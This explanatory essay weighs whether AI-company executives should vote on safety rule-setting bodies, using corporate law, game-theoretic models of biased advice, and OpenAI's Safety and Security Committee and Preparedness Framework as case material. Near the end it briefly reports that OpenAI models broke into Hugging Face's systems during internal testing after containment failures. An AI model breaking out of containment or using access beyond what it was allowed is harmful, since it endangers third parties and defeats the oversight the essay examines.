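# Should the executives who deploy AI models help set their safety rules?

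## What a safety rule-setting body decides and who can sit on it

Companies that develop the most capable AI models write many of their own safety rules. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new model, its staff test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or do other large-scale harm. The company's own board, committees and managers then apply its rules to decide whether it may use or sell the model. California and the European Union have begun to regulate this process, but the companies still draft the rules.

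Whether operating executives should sit and vote on safety rule-setting bodies is disputed in corporate governance. Operating executives are the managers responsible for building, shipping or selling models, such as the chief executive or the head of product. The difficulty is that the same person would gain from an early launch and judge whether it is safe.

The rules usually take the form of a safety framework, a published document in which a developer sets danger thresholds for its models and the safeguards each threshold requires. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to adopting one, according to the copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). It applies only to "severe harm", meaning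 death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what the "Critical" safeguards would be, so the 2025 text required the company to halt further development until it had. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

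### The bodies inside a company

A company's board of directors manages its affairs or directs the people who do. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* contains the basic rules for the boards of OpenAI and many other American companies. A board can act when enough directors attend a meeting and a majority of those present vote in favor, unless the company's founding documents require more.

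A board committee is a smaller group of directors to which the full board delegates some of its powers. Only directors can be members, so a chief executive with a board seat can vote on a committee, but a head of safety without a board seat cannot.

A management committee consists of managers and gets its authority from the chief executive or the board, who can withdraw it. A body can be a management committee even if it is called a "board". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' documents against a list of criteria, quotes one framework that puts a "Frontier AI Governance Board" in charge of all frontier model operations. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel (the company's senior lawyer). All four are managers, so this is a management committee. The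 framework scored 90% on having such a committee and 0% on naming a person responsible for each risk.

The EU code separates supervising from managing, although one body may do both. ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a summary from an association of security professionals, lists five levels at which a developer must assign responsibility for risk. The top level is the management body "in its supervisory function", or another independent body such as a council. The next level is the management body in its executive function.

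Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. This duty, set out in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, lets directors delay a profitable model for the public's sake. It does not set how much weight each interest must get, and a director satisfies it with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. The duty does have some legal force. In July 2026 a Delaware judge held that, because of it, a court could not review the sale of such a company by the usual test of whether the directors sought the highest price, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC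 in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

### Five powers, from test results to launch

Between the writing of the safety rules and a model's release, people at the company that develops it exercise five separate powers: adopting the rules, judging whether the model crosses a threshold, deciding whether to release it, overriding that decision, and appointing or removing the people who hold the other four powers.

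The company adopts its safety framework a year before anyone trains M. The framework includes a hacking threshold, worded similarly to OpenAI's "High" level, that a model crosses if it can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. A rule-setting body is any board, committee, council or officer with the power to adopt or change such rules. People who draft the rules share this power even if they cannot vote on the result. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses California's frontier AI law and the EU code, allows the executive leadership and senior safety, security, compliance and legal managers to propose changes. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the document needs. Material changes then go to a committee of outside overseers and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight",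 which does not necessarily mean that either must approve them.

M finishes training in March, and testers have it attack twenty practice networks. It breaks into seven, three of them only after a tester gives it a hint. Someone then has to judge whether M can attack a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. The framework doesn't settle this, because its drafters did not foresee the hints and the practice networks had no security staff watching them. A finding that M stayed below the threshold would remove the framework's requirement for extra safeguards.

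The company's specialists conclude that M did cross it. Engineers build filters to block requests for help with attacks, and the specialists then judge whether the filters are good enough. At OpenAI, internal safety leaders do this work as the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the group can recommend approving deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision, so judging the danger is separate from deciding on the release, though both happen inside the company.

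The release decision determines whether people inside or outside the company may use M. A model can need several such decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes research in sealed-off test environments, deployment to the company's own staff, and deployment to the public. M's head of product has promised it to customers for June 1. The filters stop 96% of harmful requests in tests, and the engineers think another month might raise that to 99%. The chief executive decides to launch on time. At OpenAI, too, the chief executive or a designee determines whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

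An override is one body's power to reverse another's release decision. M's developer gives this power to a board committee of three outside directors, who can order a delay. But their decision depends on what they learn and when, and two days before the launch they receive a twelve-page summary written by the managers who want it to go ahead. Similarly, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release even when the company's thresholds would permit it.

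The remaining power is to appoint and remove people. The chief executive hires the testers, the board chooses the chief executive, and the shareholders elect the board. Under Delaware's default rule, with some exceptions, holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove a director without giving a reason. A company can give part of this power to another body. Anthropic, for example, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees can appoint and remove four of its seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker. People who appoint directors can affect what happens to M without reading its test results, because a director who expects to lose her seat over an unpopular delay may hesitate to vote for one.

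### The conflict of interest

In the last week of May, M's chief executive must decide whether 96 out of 100 is enough. She owns shares that will rise if M sells well, her bonus depends on the year's revenue, and a rival has announced a competing model for July. If the filters fail, much of the harm will fall on people who have never dealt with the company. She has a conflict of interest, but that doesn't necessarily mean she will decide badly, and she may well know more about M than anybody who could make the decision instead.

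The usual remedy is recusal, or withdrawing from a decision in which one has a personal stake. Company law offers only a rough guide to when a stake is large enough. The Delaware Code defines a director's "material interest" as a benefit that would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity, excluding benefits that go to the company or its shareholders generally. By that definition, a bonus payable only if M ships by the first of June looks like a material interest. A rise in the share price probably does not, because every shareholder benefits, even if the chief executive's own holding is worth far more to her than the bonus. Similarly, under the rules for public benefit corporations, a director's shares do not by themselves create a conflict when she balances profit against the public benefit, unless they would create one in an ordinary company.

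The Delaware definition is also part of a section on dealings in which a company's own directors, officers or controlling shareholders have an interest, such as a sale of property to one of them. An ordinary product launch is hard to fit into that category, so a developer that wants its chief executive to step aside from release decisions will usually have to write its own rule.

### Independent of whom, and for which power

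An independent director is a board member with no job at the company and no other tie that would bias her judgment. The exact test varies by rulebook. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Under its rules, a director is not independent if, in the past three years, she has worked for the company or received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it during any twelve months, not counting directors' fees and certain pensions. The board must also find that she has no "material relationship" with the company. A large shareholding does not by itself disqualify her, because the exchange's stated concern is independence from management.

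That concern suits some decisions better than others. An investor who owns a tenth of M's developer can pass the test, and she may be an excellent person to set the chief executive's pay, since she bears part of the cost. When the question is whether to launch M in June or in July, she is still independent of management, but she shares the chief executive's financial interest because she also has a great deal to gain from the launch.

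OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires a majority of its commercial board to meet a broader test. Those directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship "or interest" that could compromise their judgment. But the board itself decides who meets this test, as boards do under the NYSE rules.

Independence can also differ from one power to the next. All three members of the committee that can override M's release are outsiders with no shares, so the override is independent. The specialists who judged the test results report to the chief executive, so the threshold judgment is not. Her staff drafted the safety framework and the board approved it in an afternoon, so the adoption of the rules falls somewhere in between. If the company advertises "independent safety oversight", the claim is true of the override but not of the threshold judgment. Even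 the override stays independent only as long as the founder tolerates it, because the founder holds most of the votes and can replace the whole committee. Under Delaware law, however, the fact that an interested person nominated or voted for a director is not by itself evidence that the director is interested too.

### Four forms of executive participation

An executive can take part in the work of a safety body in four ways.

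| Form | Presence at meetings | Vote | How it would work for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vote | Attends throughout | Same vote as every other member, on every matter | The chief executive votes on M's launch |
| Vote with limits | Attends, but may have to leave for some items | On some matters only, or with less weight | The chief executive votes on the framework and recuses herself from M's launch |
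| Attendance without a vote | Attends and reads the papers | None | The head of product presents the launch plan and hears the debate |
| Exclusion | Comes only when the members ask for information | None | The members question the head of product, then deliberate without him |

OpenAI gave its chief executive, Sam Altman, a full vote on the safety committee it set up in May 2024. He was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). At the time, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so he was voting on what to advise.

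A company can limit a director's vote by requiring recusal or by writing the limit into its charter. The Delaware Code allows a charter to give some directors more or less than one vote each on any matter, and the same weighting applies in committees unless the company provides otherwise. A developer could use this to give its chief executive half a vote or no vote on safety questions.

A non-voting observer attends meetings but has no vote. In the best-known AI examples, the observer is an overseer watching the business. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI standards in the US government, to its own board and safety committee. He is only an observer on the commercial company's board. When an executive observes a safety committee, the roles are reversed, and someone from the business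 watches the overseers. She cannot vote, but she hears every doubt the members raise, and they know that she is listening.

Companies routinely exclude executives from some board committees. The NYSE requires the committees that oversee a company's audit, set its executives' pay and nominate its directors to consist entirely of independent directors, although companies with a majority shareholder are exempt from this rule for the pay and nomination committees. Executives still supply most of what these committees read, but they have no vote and no standing right to attend meetings.

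A developer can give its executives a different role for each power. M's chief executive might have a full vote when the board adopts the framework, attend without a vote while specialists judge the test results, decide alone whether to release a model, and have no seat on the committee that can override her.

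## The arguments for excluding executives and for including them

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley are among the best-known critics of executive power at AI companies. Both sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. In 2024 they wrote in The Economist that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. According to BGR, they argued that only outside legislation could save OpenAI from its own excesses.

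Asked in a November 2026 podcast interview with The Verge whether Altman was trustworthy, Toner said that people are in bad shape if their hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She wants different structures and a larger group of people with a wider range of views.

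Her argument is strongest against a chief executive who decides alone, as OpenAI's does on releases. It is weaker against a committee on which the chief executive has one of seven votes, because the outcome no longer depends on one person's honesty. The committee could even include other executives, provided they were willing to disagree with their boss. So the case for keeping executives off safety bodies needs other premises, mostly about incentives.

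### Money, status and competition

Stopping work on a model is expensive. When the governance researcher Jonas Schuett (2023) wrote *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all committed in their safety frameworks to pause if safeguards were inadequate. He pointed out that the people involved therefore have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. M's chief executive has the same incentives when she judges whether the filters are good enough.

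Excluding executives would not remove the influence of money on safety rules. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, made this point to Stokel-Walker about OpenAI, where many directors of the controlling nonprofit also sit on the commercial company's board. She thinks "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Beliefs and reputation can also bias an executive. Toner told The Verge that OpenAI and Anthropic set out from the start to build machines at least as intelligent as people. Infobae reported that she thinks this goal has become so ordinary in California's technology industry that the people pursuing it forget how strange it sounds to everyone else. M's chief executive could sell all her shares and still believe that the world needs M by June. She may also have spent two years telling audiences it was coming. A rule about pay would not affect either motive.

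Rivals also put pressure on a company, because every week it delays a release, a competitor can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Luisa Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that no company wants to slow down first. She notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

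But this pressure falls on the whole company. An independent director of M's developer who owns no shares still doesn't want the business to collapse when the rival's model comes out in July. Competition is a better argument for the legislation that Toner and McCauley want, which would bind the rival too, than for taking one executive off a committee. Companies can also resist the pressure for a while. As Rodriguez acknowledges, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more tests.

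### Reviewing one's own work

An executive on a safety body may have to judge work that she directed. Schuett describes a similar problem among technical staff. The people who build a model often run its tests during training, and because they want to deploy it quickly, they may play down worrying results, perhaps without realizing it. M's chief executive set the budget for the filters and the schedule for the tests, so if the committee finds the filters inadequate, it is partly criticizing her.

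Many listed companies, especially in finance, handle this problem with the Three Lines Model, which assigns the work of managing risk to three groups:

- People in the first line provide products to customers, and they are ultimately responsible for managing the risks.
- Specialists in the second line help them, monitor them and challenge them.
- Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the whole system works and report directly to the board, so they do not depend on senior management for their access to it.

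At M's developer, the head of product is in the first line and the specialists who judged M's hacking ability are in the second. The developer has no internal auditors. The leading AI companies did not seem to have any either, according to Schuett's reading of the public record.

Under this model, operating executives have a lot of responsibility for safety but no part in the independent check on it. A chief executive who runs the release process but does not sit on the committee that can override her fits this model. It is less clear whether the model would exclude executives from adopting the rules. The board approves a safety framework before there is any work to review, so an executive who votes on it is not reviewing her own work, although she may be voting for rules she can easily meet.

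### Control of what the board sees

Outside directors serve part-time and get most of their information from executives, who might tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Schuett calls this a principal-agent problem because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives it oversees know far more. The three outsiders who can override M's release see only the managers' summary, so they could approve a launch they would have stopped if they had read the test logs.

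Internal audit is meant to narrow this gap. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. For M, the auditor might say that the testers counted the break-ins correctly but networks with nobody guarding them are a poor test.

Toner has accused Altman of keeping information from OpenAI's board. She said its members learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, replied that OpenAI had released the underlying model eight months earlier. They also said ChatGPT was only a research project, whose commercial success nobody could have foreseen, according to The Decoder.

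Whoever is right, Altman was on that board when ChatGPT came out. He later regained the seat, as The Decoder noted in a separate report. If Toner's account is accurate, having him on the board did not keep it informed, although supporters of executive membership often assume that an executive member will do so. Her example is a single disputed episode, but it shows that a company that gives an executive a seat also needs a rule about what the executive must disclose.

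An executive's presence can also stop other people from speaking. Suppose M's head of testing thinks the filters need another month, but the chief executive, her boss, is in the room and has promised June 1. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, write that members of boards made up of employees find it harder to play an adversarial role or talk openly about risks, and have less protection if they take an unpopular position. The committee could ask the chief executive to leave while the head of testing speaks, but the chief executive would still find out how the vote went and write the head of testing's performance review.

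### What executives bring

Fewer people have argued in public for giving AI executives a vote on safety. In their reply to Toner, Taylor and Summers defended Altman's conduct rather than a chief executive's right to sit on a safety committee. There is a much older case for having managers on company boards in general. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that managers belong on boards because they have specific knowledge of the company's activities. But they also thought that the people who approve and monitor decisions should be separate from those who propose and carry them out, so a board needs outsiders as well.

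Schuett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI ethics boards, by which they mean groups intended to promote a company's ethical behavior. A board of employees understands the company's culture and gets information more easily, because its members know whom to ask. An outside board is more independent and can bind the company through a contract, but it may take longer to learn how the company works. The paper describes design options and their expected effects, but it does not measure which boards made better decisions.

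Knowledge of the company matters most when a body writes rules that someone has to carry out. Suppose the outside directors of M's developer want every model to attack practice networks defended by live security staff. The head of security could tell them that this would take thirty people four months, and that they could learn most of the same things from a three-week exercise with a smaller team. Without him, the directors might adopt a rule that the company can only break or satisfy on paper. Schuett worries that staff may adopt a "box-ticking mindset" and comply only superficially.

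Executives can also act quickly. Outside members often have other jobs, and one company's outside ethics board held only two official meetings a year. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to respond to an emergency if it cannot call a meeting at short notice, and that a high voting threshold can bias it toward inaction. If someone finds a way around M's filters on a Saturday night, M's developer needs a person who can switch the model off that night. The need for speed is a good reason to let executives stop a model on their own, but a much weaker reason to let them launch one, since a launch can usually wait.

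Another argument for including executives is that people may take less care over a decision they think is somebody else's. Schuett and colleagues raise the possibility that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board's assessments. M's head of product could start to treat safety as paperwork for the committee. A vote might make him feel responsible for the outcome, although under the Three Lines Model he is responsible for the risks even without one.

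Companies can also ignore outsiders. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for AI and policing technology. In 2022, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. An executive member with authority at Axon might have made the board harder to bypass, but a binding duty to consult the board would have addressed the problem more directly.

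### Advice from a biased expert

Executives could supply most of this knowledge without having a vote on the rules. M's head of product can explain what a rule would cost and then leave before the board votes. But this works only if the board learns what he knows, and economists have studied when that is likely to happen.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an expert who advises a decision-maker but wants a somewhat different outcome. The expert gives up nothing by advising, and the decision-maker cannot check the advice. Suppose M's board must choose a launch date from a window of one hundred days, measured on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The chief executive knows the right date, meaning the one the board would choose if it had all her information. The board knows only that every date in the window is equally likely to be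 right.

The chief executive always wants to launch earlier than the right date by an amount b, her bias. At b = 0.1, she wants to launch ten days too soon. The board's loss is the square of the gap between the actual launch date and the right one, so a twenty-day error is four times as bad as a ten-day error.

If the board delegates the decision to her, she launches ten days early every time, and the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. In general, the loss from delegation is b². A board that decides with no information does best by picking the middle of the window, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

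The board could also ask for her advice and then choose the date itself. It couldn't rely on her for an exact date, because if it believed her answer, she would name a date ten days early. If it added ten days, she would subtract another ten, and so on until her exact dates meant nothing. She can still make a rougher statement that the board has reason to believe.

At b = 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two statements. She says "soon" if the right date falls in the first seventy days and "late" if it falls in the last thirty. The board launches in the middle of the range she indicates, on day 35 if she says "soon" and day 85 if she says "late". If the right date is day 70, she would like to launch on day 60, which is 25 days from both of the board's choices. She prefers day 35 if the right date is earlier than that and day 85 if it is later, so she has no reason to lie. The board's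 average loss is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031.

The chief executive's warning that M needs a long delay is more useful to the board than her assurance that M is nearly ready. The warning goes against her own interest, and it lets the board narrow the date to a range of thirty days, while the assurance leaves a range of seventy. A real board might reasonably give an executive's warnings more weight than her reassurances.

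As b grows, she can tell the board less. The number of distinct statements, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The board's average loss after hearing her is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The table compares the board's options at four levels of bias.

| Bias (b) | Days too early she would launch | Loss if she decides | Loss if the board decides after the best possible advice | Loss if the board decides without information |
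|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein found that a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed expert rather than ask for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In M's example, delegation beats advice whenever the advice contains any information, because with two or more statements the second term of the formula alone is at least b², the entire loss from delegation.

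Once b reaches 0.25, the chief executive can't say anything useful that the board would believe. Delegating to her is still better than deciding without her information until b reaches about 0.29. At 0.3, delegating is the worst choice, and the board should ignore her and pick the middle of the window.

This finding weakens the case for the compromise in which executives attend meetings but have no vote. If the chief executive is only mildly biased, the board would do better to let her decide than to hear her advice and decide for itself. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme, since an expert who expects a veto will shape her proposals to survive it. A committee seat is less than full delegation, because one vote in seven gives an executive some influence over the date but not control. Its effect depends on how the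 other six would vote.

### When an early launch is much worse than a late one

Under the squared loss, a launch ten days too early is as bad as one ten days too late. That simplification is tolerable for most products, but a late launch of M costs the company some revenue, while an early one might let somebody shut down a hospital's computers. The chief executive's bias is always toward launching early, so her errors are all of the dangerous kind.

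Suppose an early launch causes twenty-five times the loss of an equally late one. At b = 0.1, the loss from delegation is now 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. A board that decides without information would now wait until about day 83 instead of choosing the middle of the window, and its average loss would be about 0.23. It would therefore do slightly better than an expert who knows the right date and launches ten days early. If an early launch causes a hundred times the loss of an equally late one, the loss is 1.0 for delegation and about 0.28 for deciding without information.

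With the original squared loss, the board should stop delegating once the chief executive's bias reaches 29 days. If launching too early is about twenty-three times as bad as launching too late, a bias of ten days is enough. That ratio does not seem far-fetched, given the scale of harm OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

People who favor including executives have two replies. First, a disaster would also ruin the chief executive, so her bias might shrink as the stakes rise. This is plausible for a failure that people could trace to M within days, but less so for one that surfaces years later or can't be traced. Second, waiting might also be dangerous if a rival releases a model with weaker safeguards first, or if defenders need M to find flaws in their own networks. In that case, a late launch would do more harm than it does in the example. But the chief executive also has a personal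 stake in how that harm is estimated.

### What a chief executive tells a strict board

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert's willingness to speak depends on her bias. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), considered how it might also depend on the board. In their model, the board advises and monitors the chief executive. If she shares what she knows, she gets better advice but also gives the board more reason to interfere. An independent board monitors more strictly, so she may tell it less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendlier to management.

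The same could happen at M's developer. Suppose the chief executive learns in April that the filters fail more often in Portuguese than in English. She may report the problem that week if she expects a friendly committee to help her find more engineers. But if she expects a strict committee to cancel the June launch, she may wait and hope that her team fixes it first. Putting an executive or two on the committee might make it friendlier and lead her to report the problem sooner.

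But in Adams and Ferreira's theory, the chief executive shares information because she wants the board's advice. A committee that only judges whether an AI model is safe offers her less in return, so she has less reason to confide in it, even if its members are her friends. It would need another way to learn about the Portuguese failures. If the company routinely gave the committee the test logs, or let the engineers report to it directly, the chief executive's willingness to share would matter much less.

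### How well the models fit an AI developer

Crawford and Sobel's expert knows the right answer, but M's chief executive does not. Schuett argues that the risks of advanced models are inherently hard to assess because many have no precedent and testing methods are immature. Dangerous abilities can also go unnoticed until after a model's release. M's chief executive knows much more than the board about what the filters do, but neither knows how many people will try to get around them.

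Gaps in her knowledge weaken the case for delegation. If her knowledge removes only half of the board's uncertainty about the right date, the loss from letting her decide is b² plus 1/24 for what she doesn't know. The board's loss from deciding without information is still 1/12, so delegating is better only if b is below about 0.20, compared with 0.29 when she knew everything. At a bias of 25 days, the board should therefore make the decision itself, although it should delegate to an expert with the same bias and perfect knowledge.

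The models also assume that nobody can check the advice, which is too pessimistic for some questions about M. Anyone with access to the logs can confirm how many networks M broke into and how often it needed a hint. Internal auditors could check whether the engineers' 96% figure came from a fair sample of requests. These checks would improve the board's own decisions, so it would gain less by handing them to an executive.

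Internal audit also has drawbacks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that sharing sensitive technical material with auditors may create a security risk, and that frequent audits can burden the development and safety teams. Schuett adds that senior management can capture an audit team. Auditors whose budget depends on the chief executive may learn which questions to avoid, and the board would then have a second report with the same bias as the first.

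Another assumption is that the board knows the size of the executive's bias. In the example, it could work out what "soon" meant only because it knew she wanted to launch ten days early. M's board can read her bonus contract, but it cannot see how much she fears the rival's July launch, and she may not know either. If the board thinks her bias is ten days when it is really thirty, it will delegate a decision it should have kept.

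The models also rest on the assumption that the board's preferences are correct. If M's directors hold shares or admire the chief executive, they may want an early launch almost as much as she does, and keeping the decision from her would achieve little. Aprill has this kind of worry about OpenAI's overlapping boards.

In the model in Milton Harris and Artur Raviv's *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (2008), a board's insiders know things that its outsiders don't, the outsiders can learn things of their own with some effort, and whichever group controls the board can delegate a decision to the other. Shareholders are sometimes better off when insiders have control, particularly if the insiders' information matters a great deal and their bias is small. Harris and Raviv were concerned with shareholders' returns, but a safety body also has to protect people outside the company, and an insider's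 bias toward launching early could harm those people far more than it harms shareholders.

Even so, their comparison gives different answers for different decisions about M. When the developer writes its rules on testing, the engineers and their managers know which tests are possible, which outsiders would take months to learn. An executive's vote could be worth having there, particularly if outsiders hold the majority. When the developer decides whether to launch with filters that miss four harmful requests in every hundred, the engineers can estimate how often the filters will fail and what another month of work would achieve, and the committee can check much of that. But engineering can't settle whether strangers should bear the remaining risk so that M can launch on June 1. The chief executive has no special expertise on that question and has a larger stake in it than the outside directors.

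## How OpenAI places an outside committee over a chief executive's release decision

OpenAI kept its chief executive, Sam Altman, on its safety committee for less than four months. Its board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal and return. The first members were Altman, three other directors, OpenAI's chief scientist, and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. After Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June, six of the ten members worked for the company.

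This first version of the committee could only advise the board. It began with a 90-day evaluation of OpenAI's safety processes, in which the heads of several safety teams reviewed work they had directed. Even so, the committee recommended independent oversight. The board agreed, and in September 2024 the SSC became what OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) calls an "independent Board oversight committee". Altman and the five staff members were no longer on it. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Nakasone, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

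So a committee with an insider majority had recommended its own replacement, which is some evidence against the view that insiders always protect their own power. But the committee was only giving advice, and the outside directors on the full board may have wanted the change anyway.

OpenAI's original plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. In October 2025 she and California's attorney general agreed not to object to a revised plan, in return for nearly identical commitments to each state. One was that the SSC would stay with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation,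 and keep its power over releases.

### One release, from the tests to the chief executive

Suppose M belonged to OpenAI. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some that only its staff will use. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies.

Staff begin with automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a danger threshold. The testers use a version of M that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would look for ways to get the same results. They send their findings to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.

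The SAG then judges whether M has crossed the threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", in which experts might try to misuse the model or outside evaluators might run laboratory studies. The group considers the test scores but is not bound by them. For M, it would have to decide how much the testers' hints matter.

This judgment can take weeks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that, after more tests, it had decided the model met the "Critical" threshold.

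Once a model is over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one, how well they work, and how much risk remains. M's report would include its filters' 96% success rate and any doubts about how the engineers measured it. The SAG then recommends what to do, and it can propose a more limited release. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

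The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can accept whatever risk remains. Neither needs the SAG's agreement or even its advice, because the framework lets OpenAI's leadership act without the group's participation so that its members cannot "filibuster" a launch.

She also controls who advises her, because OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A specialist who wants to hold M back until July therefore depends on the chief executive for reappointment. Still, she would find it hard to ignore the SAG quietly, because OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasons. Employees can also ask for a summary of its recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

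Up to this point, the process is internal and well documented. The specialists can challenge the launch, but they work for the person who decides on it, so any independent check has to come from the board or the SSC.

### Who can stop a launch

Under the 2025 framework, the SSC can review a release decision and require reports from management, but only the full board can reverse the decision. Altman sits on that board, and the framework does not require him to leave the room while the other directors consider reversing his decision.

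The memorandum with the California Attorney General, signed six months after OpenAI updated the framework, closes this gap. It gives the SSC itself authority to require safeguards, including halting a release.

| Text | Who decides on a release | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, September 2024 | Not specified | The SSC "along with the full board" can delay it |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The chief executive or a designee | The full board can reverse the decision, and the SSC can review it |
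| Memorandum with California, October 2025 | Not specified | The SSC can halt it |

Where the framework and the memorandum differ on who can stop a release, the memorandum is the better guide. It is an agreement that OpenAI cannot end alone, whereas the framework is a company policy that OpenAI can rewrite. The chief executive still decides whether to launch M. The SSC has the "final say" only in that it can stop a launch. Neither text lets it order one if she decides to hold M back.

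The memorandum goes further by requiring the company to sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. If this means the company needs the committee's approval, M can't launch on June 1 while the members are still waiting for the test logs. If it means the committee only has a right to object, M can launch on June 1 unless the members act in time. The first reading gives a committee of part-time directors much more power, because they can stop a launch by doing nothing.

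The contract presumably settles the question, but OpenAI has not published it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. The best evidence of how the right works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain reports that he told the court the SSC had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. On many other occasions, the committee had also delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review.

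Kolter's account suggests that the SSC reviews at least some models before release and that managers wait for its review. This supports the design, because critics often dismiss such committees as merely symbolic. But he described requests that the company accepted, so his testimony can't show what would happen if a chief executive refused one. The public also does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

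The committee also takes a broad view of its subject. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that the SSC deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only existential threats. That description would include a chatbot so badly designed that it damages people's mental health, which the Preparedness Framework would not cover because it is limited to severe harm on a very large scale. The SSC could therefore halt M for a reason the framework doesn't mention. The memorandum supports this, because the committee can act even when a model is below every threshold. OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", so managers and the committee could disagree about whether the committee has authority over a particular launch.

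The power to halt a release is less useful against harm that happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during internal testing, when there was no launch to halt. The SSC also oversees model development, so it could have demanded tighter containment if it had known of the danger. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the attack. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation.

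### What the memorandum guarantees, and for how long

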